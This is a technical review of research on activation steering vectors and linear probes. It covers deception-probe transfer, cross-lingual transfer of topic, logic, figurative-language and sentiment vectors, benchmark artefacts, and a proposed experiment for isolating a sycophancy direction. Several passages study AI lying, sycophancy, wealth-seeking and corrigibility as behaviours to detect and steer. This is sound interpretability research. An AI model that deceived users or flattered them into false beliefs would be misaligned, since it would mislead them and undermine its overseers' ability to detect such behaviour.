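*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) shows how transfer can succeed for the wrong reason. Nyoma collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers in each of the other two with an AUROC of 1.000.

The probe was tested on subjects it was not trained on, but the prompts kept the same format. Every false answer followed a template that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognise this difference instead of deception. Cross-subject AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits that explanation because the early layers have done little processing of the facts.

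The template contributes to every sᵢ in the same direction, so it becomes part of g. Adding more subjects would not remove it. Nyoma also reports an average AUROC of 0.821 in a test that changed both the format of the lies and the model family. The template therefore may not explain all of the probe's performance, but the perfect score is no evidence that the probe detects deception itself.

### What this implies for steering vectors

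Ying and colleagues compared the steering effects of general and specific directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% or lowering them by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more probable, but had a larger effect on the wrong one. The experiment did not include random directions for comparison.

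Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for preventing them. This may be because a general direction is a sum of specific ones, only some of which affect the output. But the steering test contained only factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets. The direction from the sycophancy dataset did even worse than the general one. To find out whether a general steering vector has any advantage, researchers would also have to test steering on sycophancy, logic and role-play, where a vector for facts might fail.

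Nyoma found a larger gap between detection and steering. A deception direction could detect lies in other model families with an average AUROC of 0.933, but adding it to honest answers produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in eight attempts. Subtracting it from deceptive answers never produced the truth, also in eight attempts. We would expect this if the direction mostly represents the role-play template.

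Even the data behind the best probe would need changes to give a clean steering vector. Von Klinski's training data has three equally weighted formats. The true answer complies with the request in two of them, and the false answer complies in the third, the forced-wrong-answer questions. Two thirds of the true examples are therefore compliant, but only one third of the false ones are, so a difference of means would keep 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the activation difference due to compliance. Logistic regression can choose weights that cancel this because it fits each example's label, but a difference of means can't. Giving the forced-wrong-answer questions half of the total weight would make the two shares equal and remove compliance from the difference of means.

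## Do vectors transfer between languages?

Translating a benchmark changes almost every word. A sycophancy vector that mainly promotes English phrases of praise should have little effect when the prompt and answer are in Hindi, whereas a vector for sycophancy itself should still work. Translation is therefore a harder test than a new instruction or a new set of exam questions, which leave most of the vocabulary unchanged.

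### What survives translation

The test is still incomplete, because translation removes only some artefacts. We can write the vector as

v = concept + artefacts tied to one language's words + artefacts that survive translation + sampling noise

Translating a benchmark preserves artefacts that include the topics of the questions, the answer format, the relative length of the answers and the balance of the labels. Suppose that 80% of the corrigible answers in an English benchmark are "yes", compared with 20% of the non-corrigible answers. The difference of means contains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the activation difference between "yes" and "no". The Hindi translation has the same percentages, so its vector contains 0.6 of the activation difference between the Hindi words. If the model represents the two pairs of words similarly, the artefact will help the English vector to steer in Hindi.

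The test is also weaker if the model converts input in another language, such as Hindi, into something close to its English representation, works on that and converts the result back. An English vector could then work in Hindi while encoding little more than the meanings of some English words.

Examples written separately in each language are better evidence than translations, but they can still share an artefact if the researchers made the same choice in every language. Even switching from text to images does not remove every artefact, since the "age" direction computed from text prompts also changed people's gender in the generated pictures.

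### Topic vectors and the English pivot

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* compares topic vectors in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, using Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27b. A topic vector is the average activation on sentences about the topic minus the average on sentences about its opposite, or on general sentences if it has no opposite. For each of 72 words, such as "animal" or "thermodynamics", a language model wrote ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts in every language, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers also used a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and the text stayed coherent.

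English vectors generally worked better than vectors from other languages, even the language of the prompt and output. The researchers conclude that these models select the main words of a sentence in a representation close to English and translate them in later layers.

They support this with the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce from an earlier layer's activation. As Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. In Mandarin text, an English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma, which the paper lists as trained only on English. This happened mostly with nouns and verbs, and much less with grammatical words in Aya and Llama.

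The logit lens can only match an activation to words in the model's vocabulary, so a representation shared by all languages would look English if English words were closest to it. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar data in roughly this way. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* replies that if the representation were shared, vectors from every language should steer equally well.

That reply assumes that the vectors are equally accurate, which ten sentences per word cannot guarantee. Llama's tokenizer also splits the target words into an average of 1.4 tokens in English but about 2.1 in Dutch and German, which could make the Dutch and German vectors noisier. Suppose that all languages share one direction for a topic, and that the squared length of the noise, relative to that direction, is 0.1 in the English vector and 0.4 in the Dutch one. If the noise is independent and at right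 angles to the shared direction, then

cosine of the English vector with the shared direction = 1/√1.1 = 0.95

cosine of the Dutch vector with the shared direction = 1/√1.4 = 0.85

cosine between the two vectors = 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81

The English vector would be the better choice even for Dutch text, although the model had no preference for English. The cosine of 0.81 also matches the paper's figure of about 0.8 for topic vectors from different languages. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because adding a vector for the language made the vectors more similar. The researchers could separate the explanations by adding sentences until two samples from the same language agreed equally well in every language, then checking whether English still had an advantage.

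Another of their experiments suggests that content and language are partly separate. They took the activations for "the capital of Canada is" in two languages and mixed them in different proportions. If each activation is the sum of a fact and a language, then

α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + α Dutch + (1 − α) English

Mixing should change the language but not the fact. In most models, accuracy on the mixtures stayed between the accuracies in the two languages, and the models were most likely to answer in English. This is consistent with a shared representation of facts and a bias towards English when the model puts them into words.

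### Syllogisms translated from English

Topic vectors target single words, so they are weak evidence about more abstract concepts. Logical validity is a better test of such concepts. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from two premises, using items where the right answer may conflict with common sense. They translated English syllogisms into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and checked the translations by translating them back.

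Their simplest method averages the model's activations separately over valid and invalid English syllogisms. A linear probe, also trained only on English, predicts whether a new syllogism is valid, and the method moves the activation towards the corresponding average. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after steering for four of their six models. The last two columns average the results for each group of languages.

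| Model | English | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese | Swahili, Bengali, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 → 97 | 65 → 89 | 66 → 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73 → 90 | 69 → 88 | 65 → 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 92 | 60 → 79 | 59 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 → 87 | 57 → 84 | 58 → 70 |

The gains are large in the well-resourced languages and much smaller in the other three. In Mistral, steering lowered accuracy from 61% to 57% in Bengali and from 59% to 50% in Telugu.

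It is less clear that a vector for validity produced the gains. If C is the average for the class that the probe predicts, the method replaces an activation a with

a + α(C − a)

The researchers set α to 1, which makes the result exactly C. According to this formula, the method overwrites the activation with an English average instead of adding a fixed direction. (Their software may do something milder, because the same intervention made the models only about 2% worse at predicting Wikipedia text.)

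The averages also include only syllogisms that the model answered correctly. The "valid" average therefore comes entirely from cases where the model was about to answer "valid", so it contains the answer label as well as any representation of validity, much like Yuan and Vlachos' vector for contradictions. The answer could have come from the probe, with the average only making the model write it. Consistent with this, steering produced the right answer in 97% to 100% of the non-English cases where the probe was correct. The probe was correct 92% to 97% of the time in English and 81% to 92% in the other languages.

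The experiment mainly shows that a linear probe for validity transfers from English, and even that transfer could depend on an artefact that survives translation. Each syllogism follows one of 24 logical schemes. If the same schemes appear in the training and test data, a probe can learn which arrangements of "all", "some" and "no" are valid and recognise them in German. Rewording the English test items lowered steered accuracy by only 4 to 9 points in these four models, but rewording also preserves the scheme, so this result doesn't rule out the artefact.

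Maraia and colleagues also trained neural networks to convert the activation for a concrete syllogism into the activation for an abstract version, such as "all X are Y". In Mistral, one of these networks led to the right answer in 92% of English cases where the probe was correct, but in only 48% in other languages. With a linear conversion, the rate fell less, from 82% to 76%. The more flexible method had apparently learned details specific to English. The study did not steer with random vectors or with averages from the target languages, so we cannot tell how much accuracy the models lost by relying on English.

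### Figurative language from separate collections

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, avoided translated benchmarks by taking examples of metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm from existing collections in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Idioms are a hard case because they rarely keep their meaning when translated literally. For each language and figure of speech, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means between up to 500 figurative examples and as many literal image captions in the same language. They then asked four models to continue other captions, without mentioning style, and had a language model judge whether the intended figure of speech appeared.

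The table gives the average percentage of continuations that contained it. Each comparison tests a vector from one language on prompts in another.

| Figure of speech | Unsteered | Steered | Comparisons with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2 | 49.4 | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8 | 11.4 | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6 | 7.7 | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 of 48 |

Over all 408 comparisons, the rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, and it fell significantly in only six. Steering also made the text less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, the share of incoherent or mostly incoherent outputs rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. The share of outputs that were both figurative and reasonably coherent still rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%.

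Collecting examples separately for each language does not remove the artefact that the researchers' design introduced. In every language, the negative examples were captions and the positive ones came from other sources, including tweets for irony in English and Bengali. A vector could therefore include a general shift away from caption style.

In one control, they compared two vectors on English and Chinese prompts. The first was for the intended figure of speech, averaged over the other languages, and the second was an average of the vectors for the other figures of speech. The first raised the rate by 9.2 percentage points and the second by 6.7, so almost three quarters of the gain did not require the right figure of speech. The two vectors worked about equally well in the Llama and Ministral models. For Chinese metaphors, the second vector worked better in three of the four models.

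Random vectors had little effect when the team tested them against vectors from the target language, so the vectors from different languages have something relevant in common. This could be a general tendency towards figurative writing, or just a style unlike that of captions.

Two smaller experiments in Qwen3-8B make caption style a less likely explanation for the transfer of metaphor. In one, Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with examples from the figurative collections that lacked the intended figure of speech. The metaphor rate across languages still rose from 33.7% to 65.3%, but the sarcasm rate did not increase. In the other, a language model wrote 50 pairs of sentences per language with roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". These pairs control for meaning and genre much better than captions do. The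 English vector raised the metaphor rate in Chinese from 49% to 83%, and the Chinese vector raised it in English from 30% to 83%.

The researchers also separated the part of each vector that languages share. They averaged the vectors from the other languages into a vector m, then removed it from the target language's own vector v:

r = v − (v·m)m

Here v and m have length 1, and the researchers rescaled r to match before steering. The average m matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while r did worse than that vector in all 24. Averaging may help by reducing noise and the peculiarities of individual collections.

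In Qwen3-8B, however, the vector for Italian metaphors raised the rate by 55.8 points, and its remainder alone by 48.0. Rescaling exaggerates the remainder's role. If v and m had a cosine of 0.8, for example, the remainder would be 0.6 times as long as v before rescaling, so the test would use it at 1.67 times its strength in v. Even so, the Italian vector evidently contained something effective that the average lacked.

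In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors for metaphor, idiom and irony raised rates in other languages by an average of 22.6 points, while English vectors raised them by 7.2. Part of the gap arises because the English average includes Bengali prompts, on which steering barely worked, but Bengali is only one of the five target languages, so this cannot explain most of the gap. The collections also differ between languages, so the Bengali examples may have been more strongly figurative. In any case, the English pivot does not guarantee that English examples give the best vector.

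### Sentiment vectors from word lists

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from individual words instead of sentences. They subtracted the average activation on words that people had rated as very negative from the average on words rated as very positive. One vector used only English words, and the other used words from all 11 languages in the study. They steered with only the coordinates of each vector that helped a classifier distinguish positive words from negative ones.

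The researchers had three models continue 1,000 neutral sentences per language, steering them once toward positive sentiment and once toward negative. A continuation counted as a success if it had the right sentiment and was in the right language. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the English vector first and the multilingual vector second.

| Model | English, German, Chinese, Japanese | Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese |
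|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.2 / 87.0 | 69.3 / 71.8 | 39.3 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8 / 40.7 | 20.9 / 23.4 | 5.6 / 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 / 42.8 | 25.1 / 26.5 | 7.2 / 6.6 |

The choice of vector made much less difference than the language of the prompt. In Gemma, the vector computed from English words steered sentiment in German 91% of the time, close to the 95% in English. In the middle group of languages, the multilingual vector had a small but statistically significant advantage over the English one in all three models. Its word list included the target languages, so this was not a test on an unseen language. Laurent and colleagues also tested no single-language vectors other than the English one, so we can't tell how it compares with a purely Javanese vector, for example.

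The score combines a model's ability to write the language with the effect of the vector, so poor results in the last group do not mean that the vectors pointed in different directions. In Llama, the Javanese vector had an average cosine of 0.970 with the multilingual vector, yet steering in Javanese succeeded only 4% of the time. When Llama was steered in Javanese with the English vector, 34% of its continuations had the right sentiment, but only 30% were in Javanese. Qwen had a different problem with Hausa. It wrote 62% of the texts in Hausa, but only 5% had the right sentiment.

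The researchers suggest that long English vectors overwhelm the smaller activation differences of languages such as Javanese. But their main comparison uses the lengths of whole vectors, about 5,000 for Gemma's multilingual vector and 2,000 for its Javanese one. The part they added had a length of at most about 500, so the comparison does not show that this explanation is right. Strong steering did often produce incoherent text, which supports choosing the strength separately for each language.

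The word lists were also machine-translated from English and kept their English ratings, so any difference in topic between the positive and negative words carries over to the other languages, whatever the steering strength. If "victory" is among the positive words and "murder" among the negative ones, their translations will be too.

### When a failure is informative

A failed transfer needs controls before it can count as evidence that two languages represent a concept differently. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why, because its vectors target a language itself, not a behaviour expressed in that language, and so should work best in their own language. A language's own vector gave an average score of 65.87, compared with 63.59 for the nearest language's vector, 62.43 for a random vector and 62.10 for the farthest language's vector.

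The nearest language's vector therefore kept about a third of the advantage that the target language's own vector had over a random one, and the farthest language's vector kept none. Without the random vector, we could not have told whether the nearest language's vector worked better than an arbitrary disturbance. Most of the studies above did not compare vectors from other languages with both a random vector and the target language's own.

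A 2025 study found that languages in which models had received safety training share a refusal direction, while a 2026 study found that directions computed from two low-resource languages neither transferred to other languages nor worked in their own. If a model rarely refuses harmful requests in a language, its activations there may not provide a usable refusal vector, so the second result does not show that refusal has a different direction in those languages.

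Bengali had the opposite problem in the figurative-language experiments. Vectors computed from Bengali worked well in other languages, but Qwen3-8B produced almost no extra figurative language in Bengali whichever vector the researchers used. When they asked directly for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen produced one 21% of the time, against 61% for Ministral, which also responded better to steering. Qwen's limited ability in Bengali probably explains much of the failure.

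Researchers can conclude that two languages have different directions for a concept only if each language's vector works in its own language and fails in the other. A vector that fails in every language may not contain the concept. If every vector fails in one language, including the vector computed from that language, the model may be unable to express the concept in that language.

### Which concepts transfer, and from where

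Vectors for topics and sentiment transfer from English to other well-resourced languages. Metaphor vectors probably do too, and they also transfer from Chinese to English. The evidence for idiom and irony is weaker, because the gains were smaller and caption style may have contributed to them. Sarcasm vectors barely transfer, but sarcasm was also hard to steer within a single language. The evidence for logical validity mainly concerns a probe, as does the evidence from stories in five languages. Vectors computed from those stories could classify stories in a language not used to compute them, but they failed in the multilingual steering test.

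Transfer into low-resource languages is usually weaker, though it varies greatly with the model. Transfer out of them is mixed. The Bengali vectors for figurative language worked well in other languages, but the refusal directions from two low-resource languages did not. English is often a convenient source, but its advantage with topic vectors may come from cleaner data, and it had no such advantage with figurative language. Even when languages share a concept, a vector for it can favour words from its source language. The function vector for antonyms computed from French prompts promoted French words even when the task was in English.

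Translated data can show that a vector does not depend on English spelling or exact wording, but not that it is independent of the benchmark's topics, format or label balance, which every translation preserves. They also cannot show that speakers of the other language would apply the concept to the same cases. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their translated lists impose English judgements of what is positive, and cite politeness in Javanese as a case where local norms may differ. A vector computed from Javanese speakers' own ratings might point in another direction, and a lower cosine with the English vector would then reflect a real difference in the concept.

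## What would count as a concept-level vector, and how to test for it

To decide whether a steering vector deserves its name, we need requirements that it could fail. Philosophers have studied a similar question, which is what a representation inside a language model would have to do before we could usefully call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

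- **Accuracy.** What a probe decodes should mostly be true, at least on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should fit together. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation, decoded in the same way, should work in every subject. If truth pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, that would count as two schemes.
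- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. Earlier probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but those facts included no negated sentences. When they added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A coherent probe might also be tracking a property such as "most Westerners believe this", which is about as coherent as truth.

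For steering vectors, accuracy becomes a test of whether the vector detects the trait, using labels for the trait instead of for truth. Coherence applies only in part, because sycophancy has no logical combinations to check. Still, rewording a prompt should not change a vector's effect, and subtracting the vector should lower whatever adding it raises. Uniformity and use apply almost unchanged, but successful steering does not establish use, since a vector can push a model towards a behaviour through a mechanism that the unsteered model never uses.

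The standards also don't address sampling noise or directly exclude vectors that contain features besides their concept, and both problems matter for steering. Extra features may do a probe little harm if it still classifies correctly, but steering adds everything in the vector to the activations.

### Four requirements

A concept-level vector should therefore meet four requirements. The failures in the table come from experiments described earlier.

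| Requirement | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Compute the vector from two samples that share no examples or sources, and compare the directions | Vectors from eight stories a side classified new stories well but had cosines of only 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Invariance | Steer in formats, benchmarks and languages that played no part in computing the vector | The antonym function vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket instead of "sweet" |
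| Specificity | Measure related concepts and superficial features as well as the target | In the Cross-Rule Transfer test, a vector meant to improve reasoning made a model label entailments as contradictions |
| Causal use | Add, subtract and remove the vector, and check that the behaviour changes as expected each time | A deception direction detected lies in other models but produced no coherent lies when added |

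Removing a unit vector v means replacing each activation h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. If the model's sycophancy depends on that direction, removing it should make the model less sycophantic even when no steering vector is added.

### Side effects on other concepts

Specificity is easier to measure in image models, where researchers can label every feature of interest. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, removed concept vectors from the final representation of an image and checked whether a separate classifier still worked. They define collateral damage as

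accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal

on images that lack the concept. Ideally it is zero, because there was nothing to remove.

One of their datasets contains photographs of faces, and the classifier has to tell whether the person is male. The researchers computed vectors for 39 other attributes, such as smiling and baldness. In the model DINOv2, difference-of-means vectors detected their attributes with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing them lowered the classifier's accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points. Vectors from a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest possible gap, had an AUROC of 0.88, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Bald people are mostly men, so the average difference between bald people and others presumably includes features of male faces.

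The difference of means did much better when the positive and negative images were identical except for a watermark. In two tests on another model, SigLIP, removing the difference-of-means vector left 11% and 19% of the accuracy loss caused by the watermark, while removing the support vector machine's vector left 39% and 69%. This supports using closely matched contrast pairs, though a watermark is much easier to isolate than sycophancy.

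A reasonable test of specificity is whether a warmth vector raises warmth more than an empathy vector does, and raises empathy less. Requiring the warmth vector to leave empathy unchanged would be too strict, since warmth and empathy overlap in people too.

### A direction that detects a concept can suppress it

A steering vector can detect a behaviour yet reduce it when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report such vectors, which point towards the positive examples, in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness.

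They computed a difference of means for the output of each attention head and kept the vectors that separated positive from negative examples with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness. They then steered one head at a time at more than 40 strengths between −200 and 200, discarding strengths that spoiled the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured

inverted effect = highest average score when subtracting − lowest average score when adding

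Both ranges include a strength of zero, so this number can't be negative, and a vector with an erratic effect could do well on this measure. The researchers therefore also required the score to fall fairly steadily as the strength rose, with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower.

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers used validation questions to choose the three vectors with the largest inverted effects and the three with the largest normal effects. Many of the 45 inverted vectors still had strong inverted effects on separate test questions. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it more strongly made the answers less wealth-seeking, with a rank correlation of −1.

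This is possible because detection and steering depend on different quantities. For a difference of means v,

v·(mean⁺ − mean⁻) = |v|²

The positive examples always lie further along v on average. The effect of weak steering depends instead on v·∇s, where ∇s is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. This product can be positive or negative, so weak steering along v can raise or lower the score. Similarly, a thermostat's reading rises with the temperature of the room, but warming its sensor by hand turns the heating down. An attention head might detect a behaviour and cause later layers to suppress it, though Torop and colleagues don't establish a mechanism.

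The researchers did find evidence of the inversion inside the model. Adding a normal vector moved later heads towards their own directions for the concept, while adding an inverted one moved them away. The average movement distinguished normal from inverted vectors with an AUROC of 0.91, before the model had generated any text. The researchers used its sign to decide which vectors to reverse in inference-time intervention, which steers many heads at once. This improved results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9% and 138%. When they tried to make Gemma's answers less truthful, the ordinary method raised the truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75, but reversing some of the vectors lowered it to 0.65.

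The 45 inverted vectors show that the problem occurs in every combination tested, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the researchers searched for them. The improvement in inference-time intervention suggests that heads with inverted vectors aren't rare among the best detectors. A steering vector for a whole layer sums the contributions of many heads, so some contributions may counteract others.

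The removal test can miss a component that the model uses, because later layers can compensate for its loss. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening only on the final representation. In a language model, a fall in sycophancy after removal is good evidence that the model uses the component, but no change is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Benchmarks from at least two sources

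Invariance is hard to test without several benchmarks for the same concept. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected such benchmarks in *RepBench*. They extracted 9,576 concepts from 13,427 papers about benchmarks and grouped them into 182 categories. They found enough suitable text for 94 of these categories, which they call targets. Each target has at least two independent benchmarks, and the median is three. The collection contains 44,387 texts from 337 datasets. Reviewers examined 64 doubtful matches between datasets and targets and removed 25.

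The main transfer test holds out each of a target's benchmarks in turn, trains a probe on the rest, and measures how well the probe distinguishes texts in the held-out benchmark from texts that belong to other targets. Across 12 models, difference-of-means probes averaged an AUROC of 0.814 and logistic regression 0.808. When Li and colleagues instead split the same datasets at random, the AUROC was close to 1 almost everywhere, because a probe could simply tell the datasets apart. A researcher who reported only random splits would therefore greatly overestimate how well a direction generalises.

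Even the lower figure doesn't show that the probes found the named concepts. A control that used only counts of words and two-word phrases matched the two halves of a target's benchmarks almost as well as activations did. It picked the right target out of 94 in 10.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for activations and about 1% by chance. Much of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from topic and vocabulary.

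The positive texts also come from benchmarks about a target and may not display the behaviour. One target, "misinformation and sycophancy resistance", covers eight benchmarks and has an AUROC of 0.84. Its sample text is a trick question from someone who washed their dishes with a L'Oréal product labelled "refreshing and degreasing" and found them still dirty. A direction that detects such questions doesn't measure whether a model gives in to its users.

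One of RepBench's two steering tests comes close to testing transfer between separately built benchmarks. Panickssery and colleagues had computed a hallucination vector from 1,000 contrast pairs, which Li and colleagues replaced with 1,000 records from HaluEval, a separate hallucination benchmark. They kept the model, layer and vector length the same and tested both vectors on 817 TruthfulQA questions, none of which were used to compute either vector. Raising the steering strength from −1 to 1 increased the average probability of the wrong answer by 0.134 with the original vector and 0.105 with the new one.

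The new vector kept 78% of the effect on a third group's questions without retuning. This is better evidence for a shared hallucination direction than success on held-out questions from the same benchmark would be. But the comparison did not include a random or label-only vector, and the multiple-choice format may reward the same superficial features in all three sources.

In the other test, on refusal, vectors computed from seven benchmarks produced the intended change on 82% to 91% of prompts. Vectors from the original data produced it on 99% to 100%, and it occurred on at most 5% without steering.

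### What pooling can and cannot cancel

Li and colleagues also tested whether averaging several benchmarks gives a better direction. They took 16 targets with at least six benchmarks each, split each target's benchmarks into two groups, and tried to match each target's average from one group to its average from the other. With one benchmark per group, the match was correct 20.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% for guessing. With three per group, it was correct 33.9% of the time, and the rate rose in all 12 models.

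Better agreement between pools need not mean that either pool is closer to the concept. To see why, take the earlier model of the truth datasets, with g as the concept and sᵢ as everything specific to benchmark i, and add an artefact c that all the benchmarks share:

vᵢ = g + c + sᵢ

Averaging the vectors from B benchmarks shrinks the benchmark-specific parts, sᵢ, in proportion to 1/√B if they are independent, but leaves c the same size. The table is for the case where g has length 1, each sᵢ has length 2, c has length 0 or 1, and all of these vectors are at right angles to each other.

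| Benchmarks in each pool | Cosine with the concept, no shared artefact | Cosine between two pools, no shared artefact | Cosine with the concept, shared artefact | Cosine between two pools, shared artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With ten benchmarks in each pool, the shared artefact raises the agreement between pools from 0.71 to 0.83 but makes the vector worse, lowering its score from 0.85 to 0.65. Researchers can measure only the agreement, so they could easily prefer the contaminated collection.

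Choosing benchmarks with opposed artefacts, like the two length differences in the two-coordinate example, works better than adding more benchmarks. The best protection against artefacts that nobody has thought of is to have different people write the benchmarks, but this fails if they all use the same language model to write them.

### Removing features shared with other concepts

Another approach is to estimate the unwanted features from data on other concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces a method of this kind, Contrastive Covariance Steering. It starts from δ, the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. For each concept it also computes a matrix S that records how far, and in which directions, that concept's activations lie from the overall average. It then forms

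A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

where r sets the weight given to the other concepts. The top eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's activations spread out most compared with those of the others. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies along those directions.

In the planted-topic experiment described earlier, this removed most of the artefact without using topic labels. The vector's cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071, and its steering score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 from using labels to subtract the topic.

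The method also scored highest among activation-steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench in Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84 out of 2, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for a short written instruction. Human raters who scored 296 responses ranked five methods in the same order as the language-model judge did.

The personality tests are the most relevant to transfer, because the vectors came from one dataset and the test prompts from another. The advantage over the best alternative was small in Llama (83.1 against 82.9 out of 100) and larger in Qwen (86.3 against 81.6) and Gemma (82.4 against 77.2). However, the researchers chose the settings for each concept using prompts from the test collection, so the benchmark was not fully held out.

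Whether the method removes an artefact depends on the other concepts in the dataset. In the two-coordinate example, benchmark A gives δ = (2, 3), where the second coordinate is answer length, and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.55. Suppose that the target's activations have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, that r is 1 and that we keep one eigenvector. Suppose also that there are many other concepts, centred close to the overall average. If their variance in length is 30, the top eigenvector is close to (1, 0.24), and the cosine rises to 0.97. But if the other concepts barely vary in length, with a variance of 1, then

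A = [5 6; 6 10] − [1 0; 0 1] = [4 6; 6 9]

The top eigenvector points along (2, 3), so the vector keeps its entire length artefact. The method can remove this artefact only if answers for other concepts also vary in length.

It can also remove too much. If the other concepts include flattery and agreeableness, it may remove what they share with sycophancy. In the paper's tests, steering improved as the number of other concepts rose to about 20, but was worse at 50.

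### A decisive experiment for sycophancy

A test for sycophancy needs a narrow definition, because flattering a user differs from agreeing with them. Suppose sycophancy means endorsing a user's false claim that the model rejects when no user has endorsed it. Twelve groups each write a benchmark from this definition without seeing one another's questions. Each benchmark has a different combination of language (English, Mandarin or Hindi), format (multiple choice or open conversation) and length rule (sycophantic replies are longer or shorter). The groups also vary the use of praise and the word "yes" independently of length.

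The researchers compute a difference of means from each benchmark, checking that two halves with different authors or sources agree. They give all vectors the same length and choose the layer and steering strength on a separate pilot benchmark, then leave both fixed. For each test question, they measure how steering changes

log P(sycophantic reply) − log P(matched honest reply)

Human readers also rate freely generated replies without knowing which vector was used, because a vector could change these probabilities but not what the model writes.

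Opposite length rules separate sycophancy from length by the same arithmetic as for answer letters. If c is the effect of the vector's sycophancy part and a is the size of the effect of its length part, steering has an effect of c + a when the test benchmark has the same length rule as the benchmark the vector was computed from, and c − a when it has the opposite rule. If these effects are 0.8 and 0.2, c is 0.5 and a is 0.3, so the vector contains sycophancy but is contaminated by length. If they are 0.8 and −0.8, c is zero and the whole effect comes from length.

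The strictest test holds out a format and a language together. For example, the vector used to steer Hindi conversations is the average of the vectors from the four multiple-choice benchmarks in English and Mandarin. The two length rules are equally common among these four benchmarks, so the effect of length should largely cancel out.

Several comparisons are necessary to interpret the results:

- **Random vectors** of the same length show how much any disturbance changes the score.
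- **Label-only vectors** come from neutral replies that differ only in length, answer letter or the choice of "yes" or "no". They show how much an artefact can achieve without sycophancy.
- **Related-concept vectors** for flattery, politeness and agreement with users who are right show whether the effect is specific to sycophancy.
- **The target benchmark's own vector** shows how much steering is possible there, and a written instruction to be sycophantic shows whether the model can express the behaviour in that language at all.

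Finally, the researchers remove the vector from the unsteered model and check whether it gives in to users less often. They also check that it still agrees with users who are right and answers ordinary questions correctly.

The table gives the results that would favour each of the four views.

| Result | One direction for the concept | Vector records its benchmark | Concept and format encoded separately | Many vectors, same behaviour |
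|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, opposite length rule | Clearly positive | Near zero or negative | Positive, but weaker if format dominates the vector | Positive |
| New format and language | Close to the effect of the target's own vector | Positive only where artefacts match | Weak for the whole vector, strong for heads chosen on other formats | Positive even for vectors with low cosine similarity |
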